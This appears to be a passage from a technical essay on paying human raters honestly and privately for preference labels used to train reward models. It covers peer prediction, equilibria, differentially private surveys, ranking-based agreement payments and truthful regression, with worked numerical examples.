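| | Other rater reports y₁ | Other rater reports y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Rater reports y₁ (q = 0.71) | $0.83 | −$0.01 |
| Rater reports y₂ (q = 0.54) | $0.57 | $0.43 |

A rater who prefers y₂ expects 50 cents for an honest report and 44 cents for a lie. For a rater who prefers y₁, the figures are 59 and 53 cents. The difference is the same for both because, under the Brier rule, someone who believes p but forecasts q loses 2(p − q)² on average:

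$$E[\text{pay}\mid\text{honest}]-E[\text{pay}\mid\text{lie}]=2(p_1-p_0)^2\approx 0.06$$

Raters only have to trust that the platform's forecasts are right and that the other raters are honest; they don't have to calculate any of this themselves. If both conditions hold, each rater does best by answering honestly, so it is an equilibrium for everyone to be honest.

The six cents depend on one person's preference helping to predict another's. If tastes were unrelated, p₁ would equal p₀ and both labels would pay the same. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) describes a scheme for eliciting honest course grades, designed by a language model, that failed for this reason. The scheme scored each grader against a statistic that was independent of what the grader had seen, so a grader who always gave the same report did at least as well as an honest one.

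Nobody will spend four minutes reading for six cents. Miller and colleagues point out that the platform can multiply all the payments by the same number, and add or subtract a constant, without changing which report is best. A rater who skips the reading does best by always reporting y₁, which earns 53.7 cents on average. Reading and reporting honestly earns 55.9 cents, only 2.2 cents more. In the earlier example, careful reading cost a rater 78 cents more than a random click, so the platform would have to multiply the payments by about 36 to cover the difference. It could then subtract a constant to bring average pay down to 80 cents a label, but an unlucky honest rater would owe nearly $20. If no rater may ever owe money, average pay rises to more than $20 a label. Comparing each rater with many others instead of one would cut the worst loss to about $6.

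The guarantee also assumes that raters care only about their average pay. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025), which mentions preference labels for language models as one use, shows that raters can do better by lying if pay does not rise in proportion to the score. Suppose the platform pays $10 for any score above 0.8 in the table. A rater earns the bonus only by reporting y₁ and being matched with someone who also reported y₁, so a rater who prefers y₂ has a 54 percent chance of earning it by lying and no chance by being honest. One solution, which Miller and colleagues had also suggested, is to use the score as the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize, since everyone wants a higher chance. But the lottery makes pay depend much more on luck, so pay becomes a less reliable sign of who was careful.

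### Honesty is not the only equilibrium

All of this assumed that the other raters were honest. If everyone always reports y₁, each rater earns 83 cents, compared with an average of 56 cents if everyone is honest. No rater gains by switching to y₂, which would pay 57 cents. Everyone always reporting y₂ is also an equilibrium, although it pays each rater only 43 cents.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) proves that peer prediction with two possible answers has between seven and nine equilibria. Honest reporting is always one of them, but it typically isn't the one that pays most.

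A rating platform can prevent the crudest version, always clicking on the left, by shuffling the order of the two responses separately for each rater. Raters could still always choose the longer response, which takes a few seconds. A tip on a workers' forum might be enough to spread this rule without any conspiracy. Once most raters follow such a rule, someone who reads both responses and honestly reports preferring the shorter one earns less.

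To fix this, Kong and colleagues first choose the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend at all on what people think. They then fine each person whenever everyone else gives the same report. Nobody can affect their own fine, so it doesn't change which report is best, but it makes "everyone says y₁" unattractive. The method needs enough people for honest unanimity to be rare. They calculate that 30 are enough for a question to which between 50 and 90 percent of people would say yes. With only three raters per pair, an honest rater would be fined about 75 percent of the time on the lopsided pairs above, because that is how often the other two would agree if they were honest too.

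The repair also requires one answer to be more common than the other overall. Otherwise all the raters could swap the two labels and the platform couldn't tell. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves a related result, that honesty can never pay strictly more than swapping in a large class of schemes where the buyer doesn't know the common prior. Swapping seems a smaller worry for rating than the shortcuts, since it takes coordination and doesn't save raters any reading.

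### Replacing the other rater with a noisy average

In the original method, a rater's pay reveals another rater's answer. A rater who reports y₁ and receives 83 cents knows that the other rater also reported y₁. Ghosh and colleagues therefore compare each rater's answer with a noisy average of everyone else's.

In their model each person has one yes-or-no answer and a privacy cost of at most εv. People can lie about the answer or stay out. (The cost can also include how much a person cares about the result, because a private mechanism limits how far one report can move it.) The buyer never asks for anyone's v. Fleischer and Lyu's contract needed the exact distribution of v for each type, but here the buyer needs only a threshold, τ, that almost everyone's v falls below. The mechanism has five steps:

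1. Each participant reports 1 or 0, and the buyer counts anyone who stays out as a 0.
2. The buyer adds up the reports and adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε.
3. The buyer divides by the number of people, n, and publishes the result as the estimate.
4. For each participant, the buyer subtracts that person's own report from the noisy total and works out the noisy average, a, of everyone else.
5. The buyer pays each participant by a rescaled Brier rule, as if the person had forecast that a would be p₁ (after reporting 1) or p₀ (after reporting 0).

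Suppose 10,000 raters compare the same two answers about abortion. Those who prefer y₁ expect 60 percent of the others to agree with them, and those who prefer y₂ expect 40 percent of the others to prefer y₁, so p₁ = 0.6 and p₀ = 0.4. The buyer plans for a share α = 0.05 of people staying out, accepts a failure probability of δ = 0.05, and believes that at least 95 percent of people have a v below $100. The privacy level and the guaranteed payoff, β, are then

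$$\varepsilon=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha n}=\frac{\ln 20}{500}\approx 0.006,\qquad \beta=\varepsilon\tau\approx \$0.60$$

The noise has an average size of 167 people and stays below 500 people 95 percent of the time. Putting these numbers into the payment formula gives, in dollars,

$$\text{after reporting } y_1:\; 6a-2.70\qquad\qquad \text{after reporting } y_2:\; 3.30-6a$$

If everyone is honest, a rater who prefers y₁ expects a to be 0.6, and earns $0.90 by telling the truth or loses $0.30 by lying. A rater who prefers y₂ expects 0.4 and faces the same payoffs. If 5 percent of people stay out or misreport, a could be 0.05 closer to 0.5, and then a rater earns $0.60 by telling the truth and nothing by lying. An honest participant with a v of $100 loses at most 0.006 × $100 = $0.60 in privacy, which the guaranteed payoff just covers.

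Ghosh and colleagues prove that this is an equilibrium. Everyone with a v below the threshold does best by taking part honestly if the others below it do too, whatever people above it do. The estimate then has around a 95 percent chance of being within about 10 percentage points of the true share. That margin allows about 5 points for the people above the threshold and about 5 for the noise.

The theorem needs the non-participating share to be small compared with the gap between the forecasts:

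$$\alpha<\frac{|p_1-p_0|}{2}$$

A rater does best by reporting y₁ when they expect the average a to be above the midpoint of the two forecasts, here 0.5, and y₂ when they expect it to be below. People who don't take part can move the average by up to α. If α were 0.1, a rater who prefers y₁ might expect an average of 0.5 instead of 0.6, and honesty would no longer pay better than lying.

That could easily happen. In Lin and Strulov-Shlain's survey, 15 to 21 percent of people refused. Fewer might refuse a differentially private offer, but if 15 percent did, the forecasts would have to differ by more than 30 percentage points, and on most questions one person's opinion is unlikely to predict everyone else's that well.

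Two weaknesses of the original method remain. If only 30 percent of raters prefer y₁, each rater who honestly reports that preference owes 90 cents, because the guarantee covers only expected payoffs. If everyone reports y₁ regardless of preference, a is close to 1 and each rater earns about $3.30, more than three times the payment for honest reporting.

### Why each person's own payment must stay hidden

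Ordinary differential privacy would make these payments useless. It would have to cover each rater's own payment along with everything else, so at ε = 0.006, a rater who had a 90 percent chance of a good payment after telling the truth would still have at least an 89 percent chance after lying. Ghosh and colleagues use joint differential privacy instead, which leaves out a person's own payment. For every person i and every set S of things that others might see,

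$$\Pr[\text{others see } S\mid i \text{ reports } y_1]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{others see } S\mid i \text{ reports } y_2]$$

and the same holds with y₁ and y₂ exchanged. "Others" includes all the other participants, even if they pool what they know about their own payments.

The mechanism meets this definition because the buyer publicly posts one noisy total and pays each person based only on that total and their own report. My report can affect your payment only through the total, and the noise hides my effect on that.

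But anyone who sees both the billboard and my payment can work out my answer. If the posted average is 0.6, a payment of 90 cents means I reported y₁, and a debt of 30 cents means I reported y₂. In Fleischer and Lyu's contract, a visible payment reveals something about a person's type or price, whereas here it reveals the answer itself. A platform's payroll staff and anyone who shares a rater's bank account could see such payments. Combining many questions into one payout would make each answer harder to infer, but with no guarantee of how much harder.

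### A total cost that falls towards zero

If everyone is honest, the survey of 10,000 people costs about $9,000. Surveying 20,000 people would cost the same, because ε and each payment would both halve.

Ghosh and colleagues show that the total can fall much further under a stronger assumption about privacy costs, taken from *Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011). So far, any result of the survey could cost a person up to εv, even one that gave no clue to their answer. Under the stronger assumption, a result costs a person little if it would have been about equally likely whatever they had reported. Each result still costs at most εv, and changing a report shifts the probabilities of the results only by a fraction of about ε. The expected cost of answering one way instead of another is therefore of order ε × εv, and is at most 4ε²v for ε up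 to 1.

The guaranteed payoff in the example falls from 60 cents to 4 × 0.006² × $100, or about 1.4 cents, and the total bill falls from $9,000 to about $215. With a million people, the total would be about $2.

The bill is this small partly because the model leaves out the basic cost of approaching each person, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody will read two answers about abortion for a fraction of a cent. The payment also covers only the extra privacy a person loses by answering instead of staying out. The buyer counts people who stay out as zeros, so the published result can reveal as much about them as about participants. A person could therefore lose up to 60 cents' worth of privacy from the survey and be paid two cents for taking part.

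### From one question to thousands of labels

The example needed 10,000 answers to one question. The noise needed for a given ε doesn't shrink when fewer people answer, so it hardly affects a total of 10,000 but badly distorts a total of ten. With the same α and δ, keeping ε at 0.1 takes about 600 raters for a single pair, and the buyer would have to guarantee each of them $10. With five raters, the formula gives an ε of 12, which is too high to give meaningful protection. A developer that could reach thousands of people could still use the mechanism for a few broad questions, such as whether a model should refuse a certain kind of request.

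A rater's privacy loss also adds up across pairs. If each of the 10,000 raters labels 500 pairs, the total ε per rater is 3. The guaranteed payoffs total $300, which matches the linear cost for a rater with a v of $100, but at this ε the exact worst-case bound on that rater's cost is about $1,900. The buyer could instead limit each rater's total ε to 0.006, but the noise on each pair would then have an average size of about 83,000 people, eight times the number of raters.

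The model also leaves out the effort of reading, since it assumes people already know their answer when the survey begins. A rater who hasn't read the two answers expects an average of 0.5 and earns 30 cents for clicking on either. Reading them and reporting honestly earns 90 cents, or 60 cents more. If raters would want at least 78 cents for the extra effort of reading, even one who doesn't care about privacy does better by clicking at random. The buyer could fix this by raising payments by about a third, or by more for raters who also need compensation for lost privacy, but only if it knows roughly how much effort a pair takes.

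The buyer also sees every raw answer. Ghosh and colleagues assume that people trust the surveyor and worry only about other participants and outsiders. Wang, Ying and Zhang (2016) note in *The Value of Privacy* that most work on buying private data assumes this trust, and they study what happens without it. In their model, people use randomized response to add noise to their own answers before reporting them, and the buyer pays for reports that match the majority of the others. Because the buyer can't see how much noise anyone has added, the payment has to both cover the privacy loss and discourage people from adding more noise.

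Wang and colleagues derive the smallest average payment that can do this. Suppose the buyer wants to learn one underlying fact, each person's private answer is right 80 percent of the time, and privacy costs v per unit of ε. If payments can never be negative, buying an answer at ε = 1 costs at least 5.4v, although the person's privacy loss is worth only v. More noise doesn't help much, since the minimum stays above 3.3v however small ε gets. If v is $100, an answer costs at least $333, compared with about 90 cents when people trust the buyer. This comparison is rough, since the two models have different aims and part of the gap arises because Ghosh and colleagues' formula can leave people owing money. Still, their scheme is clearly much cheaper because people trust the buyer.

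Finally, the buyer needs p₀ and p₁ for every pair, which Miller and colleagues suggest estimating from past ratings. In one of their examples, they sort products into nine groups by the share of people who like them, from 10 to 90 percent, and use each group's past frequency as the prior. Someone who likes a new product should then expect another person to like it with probability 0.59, and someone who dislikes it should expect 0.41. A platform could do the same with old preference labels and use 0.59 and 0.41 for every new pair.

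If the same two forecasts were used for every pair, the payments would not reliably reward honest labels. In the first example, the forecasts were 0.54 and 0.71, so the midpoint was about 0.62, and raters' estimates of the share of others who prefer y₁ fell on different sides of it depending on which response they preferred. If the forecasts were 0.41 and 0.59 for every pair, the midpoint would always be 0.5, and a rater who prefers y₂ but thinks that 54 percent of others prefer y₁ would do best to report y₁. Everyone would do best by reporting the response they expect the majority to choose, as they would under a simple bonus for agreement.

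Raters can often guess what the majority will choose. A doctor may prefer the accurate answer but know that most raters will be swayed by the more confident one. Miller and colleagues describe the same difficulty on a grant panel, where an economist who knows some computer science can guess what the computer scientists will think of a proposal. Their general remedy is to let people report such private information separately. For a rating platform, that would mean more work on every pair and more information about each rater to protect.

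To set the right forecast for each pair, the platform would have to know roughly what share of raters prefer each response, which is much of what it is paying to find out. An existing reward model could supply estimates, but they would probably be worst on unusual pairs, where new labels are most useful. Later versions of peer prediction work without known forecasts by comparing raters across many pairs at once.

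## Paying for comparisons by agreement with other raters

Multi-task peer prediction, which compares raters across many questions at once, assumes that the questions are unrelated. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, point out that comparisons don't fit this assumption, because someone who prefers response a to a′ and a′ to a″ will probably also prefer a to a″. They designed a payment rule that uses these links. In 2026 the same three researchers and Grant Schoenebeck published another rule, for raters who rank several responses at once. Both can make honesty an equilibrium, but only if raters share one underlying ordering of the responses and don't know in advance which response is popular.

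### Why the questions have to be unrelated

In the simplest multi-task payment, which Dasgupta and Ghosh introduced in 2013, a rater earns $1 if their label matches a peer's label on the same pair and loses $1 if it matches the peer's label on a different pair. If both raters always report the same label, such as y₁, each bonus comes with an equal penalty and they earn nothing. Raters who read the responses and answer honestly agree more often on the shared pair than across different pairs, so they earn money on average.

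The penalty is a fair baseline only if the rater's answer on one pair doesn't help predict the peer's answer on the other. Suppose the shared pair is a against a′ and the penalty pair is a against a″. A rater who prefers a to a′ has some reason to think a is a good response, so the peer will probably prefer it to a″. An honest answer then raises the chance of a penalty. The platform could take its penalty pairs from unrelated prompts, but it would still need two raters for each pair, and raters would have to regard all the pairs as alike before reading them.

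### A bonus for one match and a penalty for another

The payment in *Carrot and Stick* takes three raters and three responses to the same prompt. Ana compares a with a′, Ben compares a″ with a′, and Cleo compares a″ with a. Let s be +1 if a rater prefers the first response named in their pair and −1 if they prefer the other. Ana's payment is

$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}}-s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Cleo}}$$

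so Ana gains by matching Ben and loses by matching Cleo. If Ana prefers a to a′, then a is probably the better of the two. In that case a″ should have a better chance of beating a′ than of beating a, and Ben is more likely than Cleo to choose a″.

Suppose the Bradley–Terry scores are 1 for a, 0 for a′ and 0.5 for a″. Ben then chooses a″ with probability 0.62 and Cleo chooses it with probability 0.38. In dollars, the possible results are:

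| Ben prefers | Cleo prefers | Probability | Ana reports a | Ana reports a′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a″ | a | 39% | +$2 | −$2 |
| a″ | a″ | 23.5% | $0 | $0 |
| a′ | a | 23.5% | $0 | $0 |
| a′ | a″ | 14% | −$2 | +$2 |

On average, Ana earns about 49 cents by reporting a and loses about 49 cents by reporting a′. Reporting a loses her money only in the last row, where the three answers form a cycle: a beats a′, a′ beats a″, and a″ beats a. Chen and colleagues show that, in general, if the others are honest, the report with the highest expected payment is also the one most likely to let all three answers fit into a single ranking. The platform can add $2 to every payment so that nobody owes money, without changing which report pays more.

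These figures are the same whichever response Ana prefers. With these scores, 27 percent of raters prefer a′, and any of them who knew the scores would earn more on average by reporting a. The scheme depends on Ana not knowing the scores, so that her own preference is her best clue to what others think. Suppose she knows that the three responses score 1, 0.5 and 0, but not which is which. If she prefers a to a′, she should expect Ben to choose a″ with probability 0.53 and Cleo with probability 0.47. An honest report then earns 11 cents on average, and the opposite report loses 11 cents. These amounts are smaller than 49 cents because one person's preference is weak evidence about everyone else's.

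### Strong stochastic transitivity

The argument about a″ relies on a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Write P(a ≻ a′) for the probability that a rater prefers a to a′. For any three responses with P(a ≻ a′) > ½ and P(a′ ≻ a″) > ½, the condition requires

$$P(a\succ a'')\;>\;\max\{P(a\succ a'),\;P(a'\succ a'')\}$$

In other words, the best response must beat the worst more often than it beats the middle one, and more often than the middle one beats the worst. The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies this because the score gap between the best and worst responses is the sum of the two gaps between neighbours. In the example, each neighbouring pair has a gap of 0.5 and a win rate of 62 percent, while the best and worst have a gap of 1 and a win rate of 73 percent.

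If a is better than a′, the condition ensures that a″ beats a′ more often than it beats a, wherever a″ ranks. If a″ is the best of the three, it beats a′, the worst, more often than it beats a. If a″ is the worst, it loses to a more often than to a′. If a″ ranks between them, it usually beats a′ and usually loses to a.

Honest labeling can lose a rater money even when the better response in each pair wins more than half the time. In a counterexample from the paper's appendix, the best response beats the middle one 90 percent of the time and the middle one beats the worst 90 percent of the time, but the best beats the worst only 60 percent of the time. A rater who doesn't know which response is which would lose 21 cents per label on average by being honest and gain 21 cents by lying. Something like this could happen if raters easily spot small differences between similar responses but find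 it hard to choose between very different ones.

Chen and colleagues assume that preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, that every rater's choices follow the same probabilities, and that each response is equally likely in advance to be the better one. Under these assumptions, they prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium, meaning that a rater who alone departs from it earns less, and that no other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same rule pays more. Random clicking, or always choosing the first response, earns nothing on average. If every rater reverses their answers, they earn as much as honest raters, as in earlier schemes. Equilibria in which raters follow different rules could pay more, but Chen and colleagues argue that these would require complicated coordination.

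The platform needs no numerical prior for any of this. Miller and colleagues' method needed forecasts such as 0.71 and 0.54 for each pair. Here the payment formula contains no probabilities, and the proof uses only the direction of two inequalities:

$$P(\text{Ben picks }a''\mid\text{Ana prefers }a)>P(\text{Cleo picks }a''\mid\text{Ana prefers }a)$$

$$P(\text{Ben picks }a'\mid\text{Ana prefers }a')>P(\text{Cleo picks }a\mid\text{Ana prefers }a')$$

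The paper also proves that any payment rule making honesty strictly best whenever the two inequalities hold must be a scaled version of this one, possibly plus an amount that Ana's report cannot affect.

The platform needs a third response to each prompt, and raters to compare it with the other two. Chen and colleagues calculate that this makes the list of comparisons at most six times as long, counting each pair in both orders. The reward model can also learn from the extra labels.

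### What raters must not know

The assumption that every response is equally likely to be the better one is about what raters believe, so a platform can't guarantee it by shuffling the order of responses on the screen. A doctor who can guess that most raters will choose the more confident answer is in the same position as someone who prefers a′ and knows the scores, and loses about 49 cents a label by answering honestly.

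A shortcut that everyone can see is a bigger problem. Suppose all three raters choose the longer response, and every ordering of the lengths is equally likely. If a is longer than a′, then a″ is longer than a′ with probability 2/3 and longer than a with probability 1/3. Ana therefore earns 2 × (2/3 − 1/3), or 67 cents on average, about six times what honest raters earned in the example. Lengths can't form a cycle, so she never loses money. If the others follow this rule, Ana earns the most by following it too. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because in its model raters' only information is their own preferences.

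### A test on sushi rankings

Chen and colleagues tested the payment on an existing dataset in which 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi. They selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the Kanto region or Shizuoka and had spent more than five minutes on the ranking. They chose women similar to one another to avoid large violations of transitivity. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random, calculated the payment, and averaged it over 100 draws.

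If all the rankings were honest, 76 percent of the women would have received a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The average payment was about 14 cents per comparison on the scale used above. A woman who answered at random while the others were honest would also have earned less.

Choosing similar people mattered little. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5 percent would have received a positive amount, and the average payment was almost the same as in the selected group. The share was 82 percent for men of the same age and region and 84 percent for younger women. It was lowest, at 70 percent, for women from Hokuriku, a group of only 23. The strong form of transitivity held for only 69 percent of the sets of three items in the selected group and 77 percent in the full dataset, so the payment seems to work despite a fair number of violations.

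The test shows that the formula would have rewarded these rankings, but not that it would make people honest, because they ranked the sushi without expecting any such payment. It also shows that the payments are noisy. A single payment typically varies by about $1.40 around its average, so an average over 100 comparisons still varies by about 14 cents, as much as the average payment itself. A platform would need roughly 400 labels from a typical honest rater before the rater's average payment was two standard deviations above zero. Scoring each label against several pairs of peers, as the paper suggests, would reduce this noise.

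Sushi preferences also test the method only under fairly mild disagreement. The paper warns that the assumption of shared probabilities may not hold when tastes are polarized, as they are on political questions.

### Paying for a whole ranking

In the newer scheme, from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, raters rank several responses and earn more the closer their ranking is to other people's. It measures closeness by the Kendall tau distance, d, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in different orders. With M responses, a rater's score against one peer is

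$$\binom{M}{2}-2d$$

which is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree. Four responses make six pairs. If two raters' rankings are identical except that one of them swaps the top two responses, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so each scores 4. When everyone ranks all the responses, the platform adds up a rater's scores against all the others. The scheme also works for raters who name only their top few responses or sort them into tiers of fixed size.

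With just two responses, the score is +1 for agreeing with another rater and −1 for disagreeing. That is the simple agreement bonus, which fails when raters know which response is popular and works when they have no idea. Chen and colleagues assume that they have no idea. They also assume that raters' impressions are what they call stochastically order consistent. Let θ be the true values of the responses, x a rater's impressions of all of them, and x* the same impressions with those of two responses exchanged. If x puts these two responses in the right order, then

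$$P(x\mid\theta)\;\ge\;P(x^{*}\mid\theta)$$

Combined with the assumption that the responses look alike in advance, this means a rater who prefers a to a′ should expect any given peer to agree. This holds even if the rater considers everything else they noticed, such as that a was only slightly better. Anyone who has read two long responses knows more than the form asks for, and many earlier schemes lose their guarantee when raters have such extra information.

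Several standard models satisfy the condition, including the version of Bradley–Terry for full rankings. The condition can fail if raters sometimes make enormous errors. The paper gives an example with very heavy-tailed noise that satisfies strong stochastic transitivity but not this condition.

The bonus-penalty payment can score raters who each label one pair, even if nobody else labels the same pair. The Kendall tau payment needs at least two raters to order each pair, but it can use a whole ranking.

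If all raters submitted the same fixed ranking, they would agree perfectly and get the highest possible score. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues suggest shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each rater, so that raters can't agree on a list in advance. They prove that honesty then pays more than any other set of strategies except one in which everyone reverses their ranking. But the proof excludes what they call cheap signals, easily visible features unrelated to quality. Their example is reviewers who rank papers by the authors' institutions. Length is an obvious candidate when raters compare model responses. Rephrasing could hide some differences in length, but it would also change the text that the developer wants raters to judge.

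### What stochastic dominance adds

A promise about average pay isn't enough for a rater who hates losing money, or who will lose access to the platform if their score falls too low. The Kendall tau payment has a stronger property called stochastic dominance. If the other raters are honest, then for every amount w,

$$P(\text{score}\ge w\mid\text{honest ranking})\;\ge\;P(\text{score}\ge w\mid\text{any other ranking})$$

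with a strict inequality for at least one w. Honesty therefore gives at least as good a chance of reaching any target. It is the best choice for risk-averse raters, gamblers and anyone else who prefers a higher score to a lower one, and the platform doesn't need to know which kind of rater it is dealing with.

The simple multi-task payment lacks this property, as Zhang and colleagues show in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. Suppose a rater and a peer answer two questions, and the platform uses each question once for the bonus and once for the penalty. The rater gets the lowest possible score only by giving different answers to the two questions and having the peer disagree with both. A rater who clicks the same button twice can never get that score. Someone whose main aim is to avoid it will therefore ignore their own preferences, even though honesty has the higher average. (With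 one label, the bonus-penalty payment avoids this problem, because lying simply turns a gain into an equal loss and the gain is the more likely of the two.)

The proof for the Kendall tau payment turns any dishonest ranking into the honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring responses that are in the wrong order, given what the rater believes. Each swap changes the score on that pair alone. Peers are at least as likely to favour the corrected order by a given margin as to oppose it by the same margin. No swap therefore lowers the rater's chance of reaching any given score, so the honest ranking does at least as well as the dishonest one.

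Adding up scores against several peers can undermine the guarantee when each rater sees only some of the responses. Suppose a rater believes that the right order is 1, 2, 3. One accurate peer has compared 1 with 2, another has compared 1 with 3, and a careless peer has compared 2 with 3. The honest ranking disagrees with both accurate peers if response 1 is actually the worst, as it is in two of the six possible orders. A report of 2, 1, 3 disagrees with both only if the true order is 3, 1, 2. Honest reporting still earns more on average, but it is also more likely to earn the lowest score. Chen and colleagues solve this by scoring each rater against one randomly chosen peer.

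The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues achieves stochastic dominance for yes-or-no labels in a different way. Two raters answer the same list of unrelated questions, and the platform sets a quota of y₁ labels in advance. If the quota is 50 out of 100 and a rater reports y₁ 70 times, the platform switches 20 of those labels, chosen at random, before counting how often the two raters agree. Raters therefore can't gain by reporting the popular answer too often. The method needs no forecasts and requires only that one rater's y₁ makes another's more likely. Its guarantee doesn't hold in general for more than two possible answers, whereas the Kendall tau payment can handle long rankings because of the links between comparisons.

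The two methods are closely related. If raters name a fixed number of favourites from a list, the Kendall tau score rises and falls exactly in line with the 2025 score, and the fixed number serves as the quota.

Zhang and colleagues warn that stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee honesty in a tournament, where pay depends on beating other raters. Raters' scores are correlated, so a dishonest strategy that lowers a rater's own score could still improve their chance of beating the others.

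In simulations with 25 raters and 30 items, the Kendall tau scores behaved as the theorem predicts. On the sushi data, Chen and colleagues report that honest rankings generally scored higher than random ones but did not dominate at every threshold. The average score fell as the researchers made a person's ranking worse by swapping neighbouring items at random. They also measured how far the expected score drops as a rater becomes less accurate, relative to the random variation in scores. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau payment outperformed the bonus-penalty payment and several others on this measure. But these simulations satisfied the assumptions of the Kendall tau scheme, and each rater ranked every item. The advantage would be smaller on a platform with three or four responses per prompt.

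### Raters who differ in skill but not in taste

Chen and colleagues say that their scheme allows for "heterogeneous agents". They mean people whose impressions contain different amounts of noise around the same true ordering. In one of their examples, the Mallows model, rater n perceives a ranking x with probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\,d(\theta,x)/\eta_n\right)$$

where θ is now the true ranking, d is again the number of pairs in a different order, and a larger η means more noise. With two responses, a skilled rater with η = 0.5 prefers the better one 88 percent of the time, and a less skilled rater with η = 2 does so 62 percent of the time.

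Skilled and less skilled raters both earn the most on average by answering honestly, but how much they earn depends on the other raters' skill. If the platform pays $1 for agreement and deducts $1 for disagreement, a skilled rater earns an average of 58 cents when paired with another skilled rater and only 19 cents when paired with a less skilled one. Two less skilled raters earn about 6 cents each. A specialist working among hurried generalists might reasonably conclude that careful work doesn't pay, though the model leaves out the effort it takes.

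*Carrot and Stick* assumes that every rater chooses with the same probabilities. The newer scheme relaxes this unrealistic assumption but still treats disagreement as error. If lawyers and their clients want different things from a legal answer, no single θ fits both groups, and neither theorem applies.

### What the payments reveal

All three papers assume that raters care only about money and not about privacy, but the payments can reveal other people's labels. If Ana reports a and receives $2, she knows that Ben preferred a″ and Cleo preferred a. In the worked example, her payment reveals both of their labels 53 percent of the time. With two responses, the Kendall tau payment always reveals the peer's label. Averaging over many peers would hide individual labels better, but it would lack the formal limit on disclosure that Ghosh and colleagues' noisy total provides.

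Concern for privacy can also weaken a rater's incentive to be honest. When Ana didn't know which response was which, honesty earned her 11 cents and a random click earned nothing. But a random click also reveals nothing about her, so if she would give up more than 11 cents to keep her preference private, she does better by clicking at random. The platform can increase the payments, but it needs some idea of how much raters value privacy to decide how far to raise them.

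The platform could also combine these payments with randomized response. At ε = 1, each label stays unchanged with probability 0.73. Honesty still pays more on average, because noise in Ana's label and her peers' labels weakens the correlation between them without reversing it. But the average payment for honesty is multiplied by (2 × 0.73 − 1)², or about 0.21, so it falls from 11 cents to just over 2 cents. To restore the original incentive, the platform would have to make every bonus and penalty nearly five times as large.

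## Training a reward model on labels that stay private

Agreement payments compare each rater with a few peers, but a developer fits a reward model to thousands of labels. *Truthful Linear Regression* (Cummings, Ioannidis and Ligett, 2018) shows how to pay people according to a model fitted to other people's data, while adding enough noise to protect everyone's privacy. The scheme works for numerical answers and is hard to extend to preference labels. Papers on private preference learning handle preference labels, but they start from labels already collected and assume they are honest.

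### Scoring people against a model of everyone else

In the scheme by Cummings and colleagues, each person has a list of features, x, that the buyer can check, and an answer, z, that the buyer can't. The answer depends on the features through unknown parameters θ:

$$z=\theta\cdot x+\text{random error}$$

This suits a rating platform in one respect. The platform chose the pair, so it knows the features of both responses, and only the answer can be false. But the answer has to be a number, such as how much better y₁ is than y₂ on a scale from −1 to 1. The scheme runs as follows:

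1. Everyone reports an answer, and the buyer splits the people at random into two groups.
2. The buyer fits one model to each group and one to everybody, and adds random noise to the parameters of all three.
3. The buyer publishes the noisy model fitted to everybody.
4. For each person, the buyer makes two predictions from that person's features. The prediction h comes from the other group's noisy model. The prediction f comes from the buyer's prior beliefs about θ, updated with only this person's report.
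5. The buyer pays the person more the closer f is to h.

The payment is a rescaled Brier rule, with constants a and b that the buyer chooses:

$$a-b\,(h-2hf+f^2)$$

People who answer honestly give the buyer the same evidence about θ that they have, so f matches what they expect h to be. This holds if the other group is also honest and its model is right on average.

Because of the split, nobody's report can affect the model that the buyer compares it with. The buyer could instead fit a separate model for each person, leaving out that person's data, but every extra model would reveal a little more. With two groups, each person's data goes into only two models, and the scheme satisfies joint differential privacy at a level of 2ε. This guarantee does not cover a person's own payment.

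The choice of model causes a difficulty that Ghosh and colleagues did not face with a simple count. Ordinary least squares is right on average, but one unusual data point can change it by any amount, so no fixed amount of noise can hide that point. Cummings and colleagues use ridge regression instead, which chooses θ to minimize

$$\sum_i (z_i-\theta\cdot x_i)^2+\gamma\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term pulls the parameters towards zero. This limits how far one person can move them, so noise of a size proportional to 1/(γε) is enough to hide anyone's data. But the pull also biases the predictions, which rewards slightly false answers. If it shrinks every prediction by 10 percent, someone who would otherwise expect h to be 0.5 should expect 0.45, and does best with a report that implies 0.45. Letting γ grow more slowly than the number of people, n, makes this bias fade as the population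 grows. The noise doesn't change anyone's average payment, because it averages to zero and the formula is linear in h.

### What honest participation requires

Cummings and colleagues make three assumptions about privacy costs. The first is that each person's cost is at most vε² rather than εv. Ghosh and colleagues also use vε² in the version of their survey whose total bill falls towards zero. The second is that a person's v may depend on their own data but reveals nothing about other people beyond what that data reveals. The third is that the share of people with a v above τ falls faster than 1/τ as τ grows, so very high values are rare.

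Under these assumptions, everyone with a v below some threshold gets close to their best payoff by answering honestly, whatever the people above the threshold report. As n grows, the fitted model converges to the truth and the total payment approaches zero. The privacy guarantee holds without any of these assumptions, unlike the one in Fleischer and Lyu's contract.

The guarantee that honest raters come "close to their best payoff" is weaker than it sounds. In the paper's main result, a typical payment is of order n^(−3/2+δ), where δ is a small positive number the buyer chooses. The most a person might gain by lying is of the same order, mainly because a false answer could reduce their loss of privacy. The part of the payment that depends on the report is only of order n^(−3/2). The theorem therefore shows that nobody can gain much by lying, but not that they would do better by being honest.

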